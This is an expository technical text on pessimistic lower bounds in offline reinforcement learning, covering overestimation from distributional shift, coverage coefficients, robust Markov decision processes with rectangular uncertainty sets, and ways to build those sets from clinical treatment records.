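# Pessimistic Lower Bounds on Policy Value in Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Data

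## Learning from recorded decisions, and why estimated values come out too high

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner picks actions, receives rewards, and looks for a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must instead find a rule using a fixed dataset of someone else's decisions, without trying any actions itself, and the rule must be ready to use as it is. Hospitals, for instance, have years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

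Estimates made from such a dataset tend to be too high, especially for courses of action that rarely appear in it. A pessimistic lower bound is one remedy. Instead of a best guess at how well a rule would do, the learner computes a figure that the rule's true performance very probably meets or exceeds, then picks the rule with the highest such figure. This general kind of conservatism has been the dominant design principle in the field, according to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

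### The decision problem

In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. A physician might check the patient's measurements every hour and decide whether to start vasopressin, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. The measurements make up the state, s, and starting the drug or waiting is the action, a. Each action brings a reward r(s, a), a number that scores the outcome (perhaps 1 if the patient leaves hospital alive and 0 otherwise). The patient then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the transition model. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

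A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward that it collects on average,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It helps to have a value for single decisions too. For a fixed policy, Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

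Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

in which s′ comes from the transition model and a′ from the policy. In words, the value of a decision is the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. To look for the best policy, many algorithms replace the average over a′ with a maximum.

A policy's occupancy, d(s, a), measures how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted: d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). These frequencies add up to 1, and J(π) is the average reward under them, divided by 1 − γ.

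The demonstrator is the group of physicians who treated the recorded patients. The behaviour policy is the unwritten rule by which they chose treatments. The learner receives their records as rows of the form (s, a, r, s′).

These rows can be used for imitation, which fits a policy to choose what the demonstrator would have chosen in each state. Imitation ignores the rewards, and the resulting policy can perform roughly as well as the demonstrator at best. Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to find which decisions turned out well, and tries to combine them into a better policy. The 2025 OVISS study, which *ABC'S of AI* describes for clinicians, applied this method to the timing of vasopressin. It covered more than 14,000 patients and projected that the learned timing would reduce mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.81.

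That figure is a projection, and in medicine projections are usually the only evidence of a policy's value. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Three had tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone. The case for most of these policies therefore depends on whether values estimated from records are right.

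### How the estimates go wrong

To outperform the demonstrator, a policy has to act differently, and the data contain less information about what happens when it does. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the task as answering "what if" questions. They identify the fundamental difficulty as distributional shift, which means that the learner fits its estimates to one set of situations and relies on them in another.

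Overestimation starts with choosing the action that has the highest estimated value. Suppose that every action's estimate is right on average, with some random error. The highest estimate is still too high on average, because it is likely to be one whose error is positive. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset holds 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset holds a single trial of each. About ten of those 999 actions will have an average reward of 1 by luck, while the first action's average is almost certainly lower because some of its trials failed. A learner that picks the action with the highest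 average will therefore nearly always pick an almost worthless one, even though it has plenty of data on the first action.

In problems with many steps, the Bellman equation carries overestimates back to earlier states. The estimated value of a state includes the maximum over actions in the next state, so one estimate that is too high by chance late in a treatment raises the estimates for every state that leads there. Neural networks add another source of error because they return a value even for state-action pairs that are missing from the data, where no observations can correct it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error.

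They measured its effects on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned from the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions recorded in it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the learner received a million steps recorded from a trained expert. It soon drifted towards actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Good demonstrations therefore do not protect a learner that maximises over unreliable estimates. An online learner makes the same mistakes, but it corrects them when it tries an overrated action and gets a poor result. A learner limited to a fixed dataset cannot make this correction because it cannot try the action.

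The second step begins when the new policy starts to act. Its choices lead to states that the demonstrator seldom or never reached, where its estimates are even worse. This happens even without maximising, as Levine and colleagues show with a result about pure imitation. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in states like those in the data, over a task of H steps. A single error can carry it to an unfamiliar state, where ε no longer applies and it may keep erring until the task ends. The best general bound on the expected number of errors then grows as H²ε. If the learner could collect states by following its own policy, and learn the right action in each, the bound would grow only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the first bound is 100 errors, which rules nothing out in a task of that length, and the second is 1. A policy that maximises overestimated values is worse off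 than an imitator, because maximising steers it towards poorly recorded regions.

### Coverage

How exposed a policy is to all this depends on how well the data represent the places it goes. Write μ(s, a) for the share of the dataset that falls on each state-action pair. The concentrability coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio of its occupancy to that share:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

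If a policy spends 10% of its time on a decision that makes up 0.1% of the records, C(π) is at least 100. If it ever makes a decision that the records lack, C(π) is infinite. The smallest possible value is 1, when the policy makes every decision exactly as often as it appears in the data. The coefficient matters because a learner can hope to control an estimate's error only on the data, not along the policy's own path. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that the mean squared error along that path is at most C(π) times the mean squared error on the data.

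A learner that maximises its estimates needs C to be small for every policy it might consider, since it could overestimate the value of any one of them and choose it. Theorists call this demanding condition all-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which each path is a separate policy. Two choices at each of 20 steps give about a million paths, and whatever the dataset, the largest C is at least the number of paths. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, makes a similar point about the board game Go. Playing every move in every position equally often would cover all policies, but C would then grow with the number of positions. Single-policy coverage requires only that C be small for one good policy. Records from competent physicians may well meet this weaker condition, and pessimism is a way to learn from data that meet only this condition.

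### A two-action example

This example again has a single state, with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The dataset holds 1,000 records of action A, with mean reward 0.70, and 2 records of action B, with mean reward 1.0. Choosing by mean reward would select B. But if B's reward were 1 only half the time and 0 otherwise, both records would still show a 1 in a quarter of datasets.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true mean of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 lies more than √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) below the observed mean with probability at most δ. If δ = 0.025 for each of the two actions, the probability that either bound fails is at most 5%.

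| Action | Records | Mean reward | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The lower bounds reverse the ranking, so a learner that uses them picks A. More data could reverse it again, since B's bound would pass A's after 16 records if all of them showed a reward of 1. In the thousand-action case, the same formula, with the 5% divided among the thousand actions, typically gives the good action a lower bound of about 0.97. For an action with a single trial, the bound is at most zero.

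### The inequality behind pessimism

Choosing by lower bounds comes with a guarantee, and the proof takes two lines. Let L(π) be a lower bound that is valid for all policies at once, so that L(π) ≤ J(π) for every π, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest L, and let π′ be any comparator, meaning any policy against which one would like to measure π̂. Then

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − L(π̂), because L(π̂) is no higher than J(π̂);

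J(π′) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − L(π′), because no policy has a higher L than π̂.

Combining these inequalities gives J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − L(π′). The learned policy falls short of any comparator by at most the gap between the comparator's true value and its lower bound. This gap does not depend on errors in the estimates for other policies. However, the lower bound must hold for all policies at once because π̂ depends on the data, and a bound that is valid for each policy separately could still fail for the one that the maximisation selects.

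When the data cover the comparator well, a good method can make the comparator's gap small, which is why single-policy coverage is enough. In a problem with many steps, L cannot be computed by averaging each action's rewards, because value also depends on which states the actions lead to. One way to construct L is to take the lowest value over all transition models that fit the data.

Buckman and colleagues reach the same inequality from a more general one, which shows what a learner without pessimism is up against. For a learner that maximises any estimate Ĵ, with π* the best policy,

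J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min over π of [J(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + max over π of [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

The first term is small as long as there is one good policy that the estimate does not badly underrate. The second is small only if the estimate overrates no policy, which is hard to ensure because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A valid lower bound removes the second term. Buckman and colleagues concede that a learner without pessimism will not do this badly on every problem. They argue informally that it usually will, because good policies are rare and the data cover most policies poorly, so the overrated policy the learner chooses is probably bad.

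They also warn against subtracting the same large constant from every estimate. This gives a valid lower bound, but it leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the guarantee worthless, because the comparator's gap grows by the same constant. The deduction has to be larger where data are scarcer.

In experiments on an 8-by-8 grid with 2,000 recorded moves, they varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal. As their theory predicts, imitation did well only when the behaviour policy did, and a learner without pessimism did poorly on data from a near-deterministic demonstrator, however skilled. A learner that was more pessimistic where data were scarcer did best overall. They then used neural networks on four simplified Atari games. Lacking a sound way to measure a network's uncertainty, they instead penalised departures from the behaviour policy. The learner with this cruder pessimism learned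 well from exploratory data and also copied near-optimal play, except on Freeway, where it stayed close to imitation while the learner without pessimism came near the optimum on mixed data. The Atari results are suggestive at best, because each setting had only three runs.

### What the inequality leaves open

The guarantee depends on what the data cover. In the two-action example, if B's true mean is 0.95 and A's is 0.70, the pessimistic learner loses 0.25 by choosing A. The inequality allows this loss because B's gap is 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91. A pessimistic learner will not find a good action that never appears in the records. Levine and colleagues regard this as a limit of the offline setting itself, where the learner cannot explore, and assume that the data reach the high-reward regions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states that when the coverage coefficient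 for the target policy is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

The proof also assumes that L is valid, but value estimates can be wrong for reasons other than thin data. Physicians may give a drug for reasons that are not recorded, so that patients who received it differ from those who did not in ways that the state s leaves out. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, which used a pessimistic algorithm, acknowledges that the method reduces overestimation of poorly supported actions but cannot remove this bias.

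Careless preparation of the records can also make estimated values too high. Frost and colleagues trained policies for insulin dosing on simulated patients, after grouping the records into blocks of two or four hours, as many medical studies do. Evaluation on the grouped records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the demonstrator's, but the policies actually matched the demonstrator or did worse, even though one of the training algorithms was pessimistic. Grouping had often reversed the apparent order of cause and effect, so that a rise in blood sugar seemed to follow the insulin a clinician had given to treat it. A margin based on the number of records would not have corrected for this error, and it would have shrunk as more records of the same kind were added.

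## The worst-case value over a set of transition models

Records rarely determine the transition probabilities exactly. Suppose ten patients in a certain state received vasopressin and seven had stabilised an hour later. The best estimate of the chance of stabilising is 0.7, but 0.5 or 0.85 would also be believable. An uncertainty set contains every transition model that the learner treats as possible. A policy's lowest value under any model in the set is a lower bound on its true value, as long as the set includes the true model.

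### The max-min problem

Write J(π, P) for the value of policy π when the transitions follow model P, and 𝒫 for the uncertainty set. The robust value of a policy is its minimum over the set:

J_rob(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

A robust policy makes this minimum as high as possible. It solves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

A Markov decision process with this objective is called a robust Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave and brings results from many later papers into a single framework.

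Theorists often describe the problem as a game in which one player picks the policy, and then an adversary picks the model in 𝒫 that gives that policy the lowest value. The adversary just represents the minimum over 𝒫 and doesn't imply that anything in the hospital is hostile.

If the true model P₀ is in 𝒫, the minimum over 𝒫 can be no greater than the value under P₀, so J_rob(π) ≤ J(π, P₀) for every policy π. If 𝒫 includes P₀ with probability 1 − δ, the robust value is therefore a lower bound with at least that probability, as Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) state in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*.

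Whether the set includes the true model does not depend on the policy, so the bound holds for all policies at once, as the guarantee for pessimistic learning requires. With 20 states and 2 actions, there are 40 state-action pairs but about a million policies that fix one action per state. If the margins hold for all 40 pairs, the bounds are valid for all of these policies.

### Why the minimum can be hard to find

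Finding the worst model for a known policy is NP-hard for a general uncertainty set, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The reverse problem of finding the best policy for a known model, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, is tractable.

Grand-Clément proves this with a construction adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. In it, a traveller moves between towns connected by one-way roads, starting in the first town and earning 1 on every visit there. The traveller has no decisions to make, and the adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The uncertainty set also requires the probabilities on the roads into each town to add up to 1, just as those on the roads out of it do. The adversary tries to delay each return to the first town for as long as possible. The longest conceivable delay is possible only if some round trip passes through every town exactly once. Deciding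 whether a map has such a round trip is a classic NP-hard problem, so computing the minimum is at least as hard. The condition on incoming roads makes the problem difficult because it ties the probabilities in one town to those in all the others.

Grand-Clément reports that finding the policy with the highest worst-case value is NP-hard in general, even when the set contains only two models. A given policy is still simple to evaluate by computing its value under each model and taking the lower one. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions because J is linear in the rewards, whereas transition probabilities multiply together over many steps.

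The policy with the best worst-case value may also need to randomize and to remember past events, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that picks a fixed action in each state. One of Grand-Clément's examples, put in medical terms, shows why. A patient has repeated attacks of an illness. One of two drugs always stops an attack and the other never does, but the records do not show which is which. Each success earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 per attack. A physician whose choice depends only on the current state can do no better than toss a coin at every attack, which earns 5 on average whichever drug works. A physician who tosses a coin only at the first attack, watches the result and then uses the drug that works earns 9.5 on average. Grand-Clément credits the general result, that a robust policy may need the whole history, to Wiesemann and colleagues (2013).

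### Rectangularity

Most work on robust Markov decision processes avoids these difficulties by restricting the shape of the set. A set is sa-rectangular if the adversary can choose the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair separately. Such a set 𝒫 is the product of sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each pair. A set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose separately for each state but may face restrictions that link the actions within a state. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

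The set in the drug example is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, because knowing that exactly one drug works links two actions in the same state. If instead an unknown sensitivity to vasopressin affected how a patient responds in every state, the set would be neither, because fixing the response in one state would also fix it in the others.

Satia and Lave already used what is now called the sa-rectangular model. Its modern form comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Both gave algorithms for finding the minimum under several measures of distance between a candidate model and the estimated one. Wiesemann and colleagues introduced the name "s-rectangular" in 2013.

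### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity makes it possible to break the problem into single steps. Take an sa-rectangular set, and let V(s) be the highest worst-case total that any policy can secure from state s. Suppose that the policy takes action a in s. The adversary then chooses the next-state probabilities p for this pair. This choice leaves all its other options open, so it can still hold the policy to V(s′) in whichever state s′ comes next. The most damaging choice is therefore the p with the lowest average of V(s′). The best response is to take the action for which the result is highest:

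V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states. This is the robust Bellman equation. If the same state comes up again later, the same p is still the most damaging, so one fixed model is enough to attain the minimum. To evaluate a given policy instead of finding the best one, the learner replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the actions that the policy takes.

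Computing the bracket for one state-action pair is called a backup. Suppose, for example, that an action leads to one of three states, worth 0, 5 and 10, with estimated probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Let 𝒫(s, a) contain every set of probabilities within an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) of 0.4 from these estimates. Moving probability from one state to another changes two entries by the same amount, so the adversary can move up to 0.2. It lowers the expected value most by moving all 0.2 from the best state to the worst, which reduces the value by 10 per unit of probability moved.

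| | Worth 0 | Worth 5 | Worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Worst case within 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

If the action brings no immediate reward and γ is 0.9, the backup gives 4.95 instead of 6.75. With a large enough distance, the adversary would move all the probability out of the best state and then take some from the next best. At a distance of 1.6, for example, it could move 0.8 and leave probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

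As in the two-action example, the action with more data can have the higher worst-case value despite a lower estimate. A second action with estimated probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and a distance of only 0.1 would average 7 but have a worst case of 6.5.

The loss depends on the values of the next states as well as on the size of the set. If all three states were worth 5, the worst case would equal the estimate no matter how uncertain the probabilities were. Guo and colleagues criticise methods that subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the transition is uncertain for a similar reason. The uncertainty does no harm if the possible next states all lead to much the same future.

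### Why the calculation converges

The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, so the learner starts with any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. If two guesses differ by at most x in every state, their averages under any one model differ by at most x, and so do their minimums over a set of models. After discounting, the difference is at most γx, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it. Each round therefore multiplies the largest gap between the guess and the solution by at most γ, which also shows that there is only one solution. Iterating the ordinary Bellman equation converges at the same rate, as Jiang and Xie note.

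With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 10, the error falls below 0.1 within 44 rounds. The policy derived from V can have a larger error, however. If V is within ε of the solution, then by Grand-Clément's bound the policy's worst-case value can fall short of the best by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 18ε here. Guaranteeing a policy whose worst-case value is within 0.1 of the best therefore takes 72 rounds. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so problems with γ closer to 1 take longer.

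An s-rectangular set requires more computation in each round, because each state requires solving a small max-min problem. The adversary now chooses the probabilities for all actions in a state together, so the policy may do better by randomising. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy takes the first of two actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The set also has to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The drug example shows why, because its set has only two models and a physician can find out which is true from a single attack. If the set also includes a model in which each drug works half the time, nothing learned from the first attack helps under that model, and tossing a coin every time is again the best the physician can do.

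| Uncertainty set | Form of a robust policy | Work needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| General | May depend on the whole history | NP-hard, even for some sets of two models |
| s-rectangular and convex | Depends on the current state, may randomise | A max-min problem for each state in every round |
| sa-rectangular | One fixed action in each state | A minimisation for each state-action pair in every round |

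The repeated calculation converges even when the set is not rectangular, but the answer may be wrong because each backup handles one state at a time and ignores links between states. Grand-Clément proves that no condition weaker than rectangularity is enough in general. If the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting states and discount factor, then the set must be rectangular once its mixtures are included. Some non-rectangular sets remain tractable under further assumptions, such as when the reward does not depend on the next state.

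### What rectangularity costs

A learner can still use the robust Bellman equation when there is a known link between transition probabilities, but it has to discard the link. It replaces the original set with its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The lower bound remains valid because the extension includes every model in the original set, but it may be far lower because the extension can also include models that the link rules out.

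In the drug example, the original two-model set gives a robust value of 9.5. Adding mixtures to make the set convex lowers this to 5. The sa-rectangular extension lowers it to 0, because the adversary can now make both drugs fail, although the physician knows that one of them works. Every policy then has the same robust value, so the bound can't be used to choose between them.

Ignoring links between states can loosen the bound just as much. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, A and B, and only one action. The process starts in A and earns a reward of 1 each time it stays in the same state. The only unknown is q, the probability that the next state is A, which is the same from both states. With γ = 0.9, the worst value of q is about 0.47 and gives a robust value of about 4.99, out of a possible 10. In the s-rectangular extension, the adversary can set q to 0 in A and to 1 in B,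 so the process always switches states and the robust value is 0.

That answer would be correct if q could change at every step. Grand-Clément shows that an adversary who picks a new model from 𝒫 at each step, after seeing the current state, can lower a policy's value exactly as much as the worst fixed model in the s-rectangular extension. Assuming s-rectangularity therefore adds no excess caution if the environment can change this way, but it is too cautious for a learner facing one fixed, unknown model, because it guards against changes that cannot happen.

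Even if there are no links to discard, a rectangular set allows every estimate to be wrong in the most damaging direction at once. If the errors come from separate samples, some will probably favour the policy and others will not, so they partly cancel. The robust value adds up the worst case at every step without accounting for this cancellation, so its excess pessimism tends to grow with the length of the task.

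### Excess caution from the worst case itself

Some of the caution comes from the max-min objective rather than from rectangularity. Guo and colleagues object that the robust value depends on a single pessimistic model and ignores how policies perform under the others. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two possible models and the highest worst-case value is 1. Some of the policies that achieve this earn 1 under both models, while others earn 1 under the first and 2 under the second. The max-min objective ranks them equally. It also rejects a policy that earns 0.5 under the first model and 4 under the second, even if the second is much more likely. A learner can break the ties by choosing the tied policy with the highest total across the models, but the rejected policy would still be rejected.

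Guo and colleagues also object to fixing the set before choosing the policy. If the true model lies outside the set but gives the policy a value above the minimum over the set, the bound still holds. A set built for 95% confidence may therefore produce a bound that holds far more often than 95% of the time and is lower than it needs to be. Avoiding this would require a different set for each policy, made up of the models under which that policy does best.

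Their alternative is to keep a probability distribution over models. At each step, the method draws N candidate models from this distribution and uses the one that gives the k-th lowest value. When N and k are both 1, this is an ordinary average over models, and raising N with k fixed makes the method more pessimistic. The method retains information about which models are likely, but its result is no longer a lower bound with a stated probability, and it depends on how good the distribution is. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) also calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic, because such analysis treats the environment as an opponent, and averages over the set instead.

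### Ignorance and change

The appropriate size of an uncertainty set depends on why it is used. If it represents ignorance about a fixed environment, it should shrink as records accumulate. In the three-state backup, each 0.1 of allowed L1 distance lowers the worst-case value by 0.5. If the distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, four times as many records would halve it from 0.4 to 0.2 and raise the worst-case value from 5.5 to 6.5. A hundred times as many would raise it to 7.3. The robust value approaches the true value as the data grow, provided that the records cover the relevant actions.

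A set can also guard against a difference between the environment that produced the data and the one in which the policy will act. Nikulski and colleagues describe such sets, in which a chosen "robustness budget" limits how far each transition probability may move. Their examples are a robot that moves onto ground with different friction and a drone that meets different winds. More data from the old environment would make the estimated model more accurate but would not show how far the new environment might differ. The set therefore keeps its size, and the worst case in the three-state example stays at 5.5 however many records the learner has.

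The probability 1 − δ also means something different when the set is meant to guard against change. In a fixed environment, we can use statistics to establish how often a given method of building the set will include the true model. If the environment changes, the set includes the new one only if someone has correctly judged how large the change could be, and the old records cannot confirm that judgement.

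A learner may need protection against both estimation error and a change in the environment. If the estimate is within an L1 distance of 0.1 of the old environment, and the new environment is within 0.4 of the old one, then the new environment is within 0.5 of the estimate. In the three-state example, a set of transition models with radius 0.5 around the estimate gives a worst-case value of 5.0. As more records come in, the estimation error shrinks towards zero and the bound rises towards a limit of 5.5.

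## Building the set of models from data

The robust Bellman equation takes the uncertainty set as given, so a learner must first decide how far the transition probabilities may lie from those estimated from the records. The worst-case value may not be a lower bound if the set is too small, and the bound is too low to be useful if the set is too large. A learner can size the set by counting outcomes, by comparing how well candidate models explain the records, or by training several neural networks and treating all of their predictions as possible.

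### Balls around observed frequencies

The counting method needs only a tally of how often each next state followed each state-action pair. Suppose that a pair has n records and k possible next states. The observed frequencies, p̂, serve as the estimate. The set contains every p whose L1 distance from p̂, written ‖p̂ − p‖₁, is at most some radius β. An inequality that Tsachy Weissman and coauthors published in 2003 limits the chance that the true probabilities lie farther away:

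Pr(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ β) ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) exp(−nβ²/2).

The factor 2ᵏ − 2 is the number of ways to pick out some but not all of the next states. If the L1 distance is β, the total probability of at least one such group is off by β/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this for each group, and adding up the chances gives the result. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for β gives the radius

β = √[(2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ)],

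which Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, use for a single pair. With only two possible next states, the ball is the same as a Hoeffding interval for one probability, as *What Are the Odds?* (2024) shows. For the ten vasopressin patients of whom seven stabilised, the 95% range for the chance of stabilising runs from 0.27 to 1.

In the three-state backup, the next states are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the estimated average is 7.5. With 100 records and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.31. The adversary can move probability equal to half the radius from the best state to the worst, which lowers the average to about 5.95. With 10 records, the radius is 0.98 and the worst-case average is 2.6.

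These figures cover one state-action pair, but a bound on a whole policy's value needs the true probabilities to be in the ball for every pair. With S states and A actions, Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use the radius √[(2/n) ln(SA·2ˢ/δ)], in which the exponent is the number of states. With this radius, the worst-case value is a lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ. For three states and two actions, the radius at 100 records rises to 0.37 and the backup falls to about 5.65.

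The number of records for a pair is also random, but the inequality assumes a fixed n. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by dividing δ among all the counts that could occur, which enlarges the radius only through the logarithm. If a pair has no records, its radius is 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the ball contains every distribution and the adversary can put all the probability on the worst state.

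Balls work badly when each state-action pair has few records. A state made up of a dozen exact measurements may never occur twice, and in the three-state example the radius stays above 2 until a pair has three records. The radius also grows with the number of possible next states, k, because ln(2ᵏ − 2) grows in proportion to k. With 100 possible next states, a pair would need about 1,500 records instead of 100 to reach a radius of 0.31. To shrink the balls in their experiments, Petrik and Russell treat any next state that never followed a pair in the data as impossible for that pair. This also rules out any real complication that was too rare to appear in the records.

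### A smaller set that can miss the true model

A lower bound does not require the set of models to contain the true model. Suppose someone had fixed the values 0, 5 and 10 before seeing any data. Each record would then be a single number between 0 and 10, and Hoeffding's inequality would directly give a lower bound on the average.

| Records | 95% bound from the L1 ball | 95% bound for one value function fixed in advance |
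|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

With 100 records, a ball of radius 0.245 would also give a lower bound of 6.3. Weissman's inequality guarantees only a 70% chance that this smaller ball contains the true probabilities, but the bound on the average holds with 95% probability because most probabilities outside the ball do not bring the average below 6.3. For example, true probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 lie outside the ball but give an average of 6.75. The larger ball covers errors in every group of next states at once, while a single value function is sensitive to errors in only one direction. The difference is modest with three next states but grows with their number, k, because the interval for a fixed value function does not depend on k.

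A real learner computes its value function from the same records, so the function is not fixed in advance. Petrik and Russell avoid this problem with a Bayesian analysis, in which the data are given and the transition model is uncertain, so a value function computed from the data counts as fixed. Their method starts with a small set of models that is safe for one guessed value function. It finds the best robust policy for that set, adds the resulting value function to the list, and rebuilds the set, repeating these steps until the bound is safe for the current policy. The process may not end by itself, in which case the learner can fall back on ordinary balls.

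One test used a single backup with five next states, 200 simulated datasets of each size and a target of 95% confidence. Bounds from sets designed to contain the true model never failed, which means they were lower than they needed to be. Bounds from the new method failed about 5% of the time, as intended. In two complete decision problems, however, the new method's bounds never failed either, so they were still lower than necessary. The method also requires a prior distribution over transition models, and a poor prior would undermine the stated confidence.

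Wang, Xiong and Zou (2024), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a method that needs no prior. They call it distributionally robust because it optimises against the worst probability distribution in a set. They first analyse sets much like the L1 balls above and find that the number of records needed grows with S². One factor of S arises because the number of records each pair needs is proportional to the number of possible next states. The other arises because the comparator may visit all S states, so the records must be shared among them.

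To remove the first factor, they measure distance differently. Their second set contains every q for which

Σ (q(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′) ≤ R, with R proportional to 1/n up to a logarithm.

The sum is the chi-square divergence. Within this set, the worst-case average is roughly the estimated average minus √(R × variance), where the variance is of the next state's value under p̂. The deduction is therefore a multiple of the ordinary standard error and has no factor that grows with the number of next states. The set often excludes the true model. For instance, it excludes any model that gives positive probability to a next state that never followed the pair in the data, since p̂(s′) = 0 would make the sum infinite.

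Without containment, the usual proof fails at one step. Write π̂ for the learned policy, J_rob for its worst-case value over the set and Ĵ for its value under the estimated model. The usual proof relies on J_rob(π̂) − J(π̂) being at most zero. Wang and colleagues split this difference in two:

J_rob(π̂) − J(π̂) = [J_rob(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is never positive, because the estimated model belongs to the set. The second is ordinary estimation error and can have either sign. Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but is tighter when the variance is small, bounds this error. Both brackets are of the order of a standard error, so the pessimism in the first offsets much of the possible overestimate in the second. The proof relies on this partial cancellation instead of containment, so the worst-case value can exceed the true value, but only by an amount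 small enough to preserve the final guarantee.

The number of records needed for a shortfall of at most ε falls from order S²C/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) to order SC/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring logarithms. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, that is a thousandfold reduction if the constants are equal. The better rate applies only above a minimum dataset size of order 1/((1 − γ)SCμ²), where μ is here the fraction of records that contain the rarest recorded pair. In the same example, if μ is 0.1% and C is 2, the minimum is around 50,000 records. The constants in the definition of R are also large, so the new set is guaranteed to be smaller than the old one only in problems with at least a few hundred states.

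The guarantee limits how far the learned policy falls short of a comparator, but it does not show that J_rob(π̂) is a lower bound on the policy's value. Wang and colleagues concede that J_rob(π̂) may not be a conservative estimate, although elsewhere they call it pessimistic. A hospital that wants a defensible minimum for a policy's performance would still need a set of models that contains the true one, or some other valid bound.

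### Likelihood sets

Counting treats every state-action pair as a separate problem. If patients with similar blood pressure respond similarly to a drug, a good model should use records from one state to learn about another. A likelihood set makes this possible. It starts from a class ℳ of candidate models, each of which gives transition probabilities for every state and action. The learner scores each candidate by the average logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the recorded next states, and keeps those that score almost as well as the best:

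𝒫 = {P in ℳ : average ln P(s′ | s, a) ≥ highest average in ℳ − ζ}.

A candidate model is kept if its fit to the data is within a slack ζ of the best fit. These candidates form a version space, the set of models that the data have not ruled out.

Suppose 100 records of the three-state backup show the three outcomes 10, 30 and 60 times. The best-fitting probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A model with probabilities 0.15, 0.3 and 0.55 has an average of 7.0 and makes these records about 3 times less probable, so it remains plausible. A model with 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45 has an average of 6.0 but makes the records about 3,300 times less probable. A reasonable slack would keep the first alternative and reject the second.

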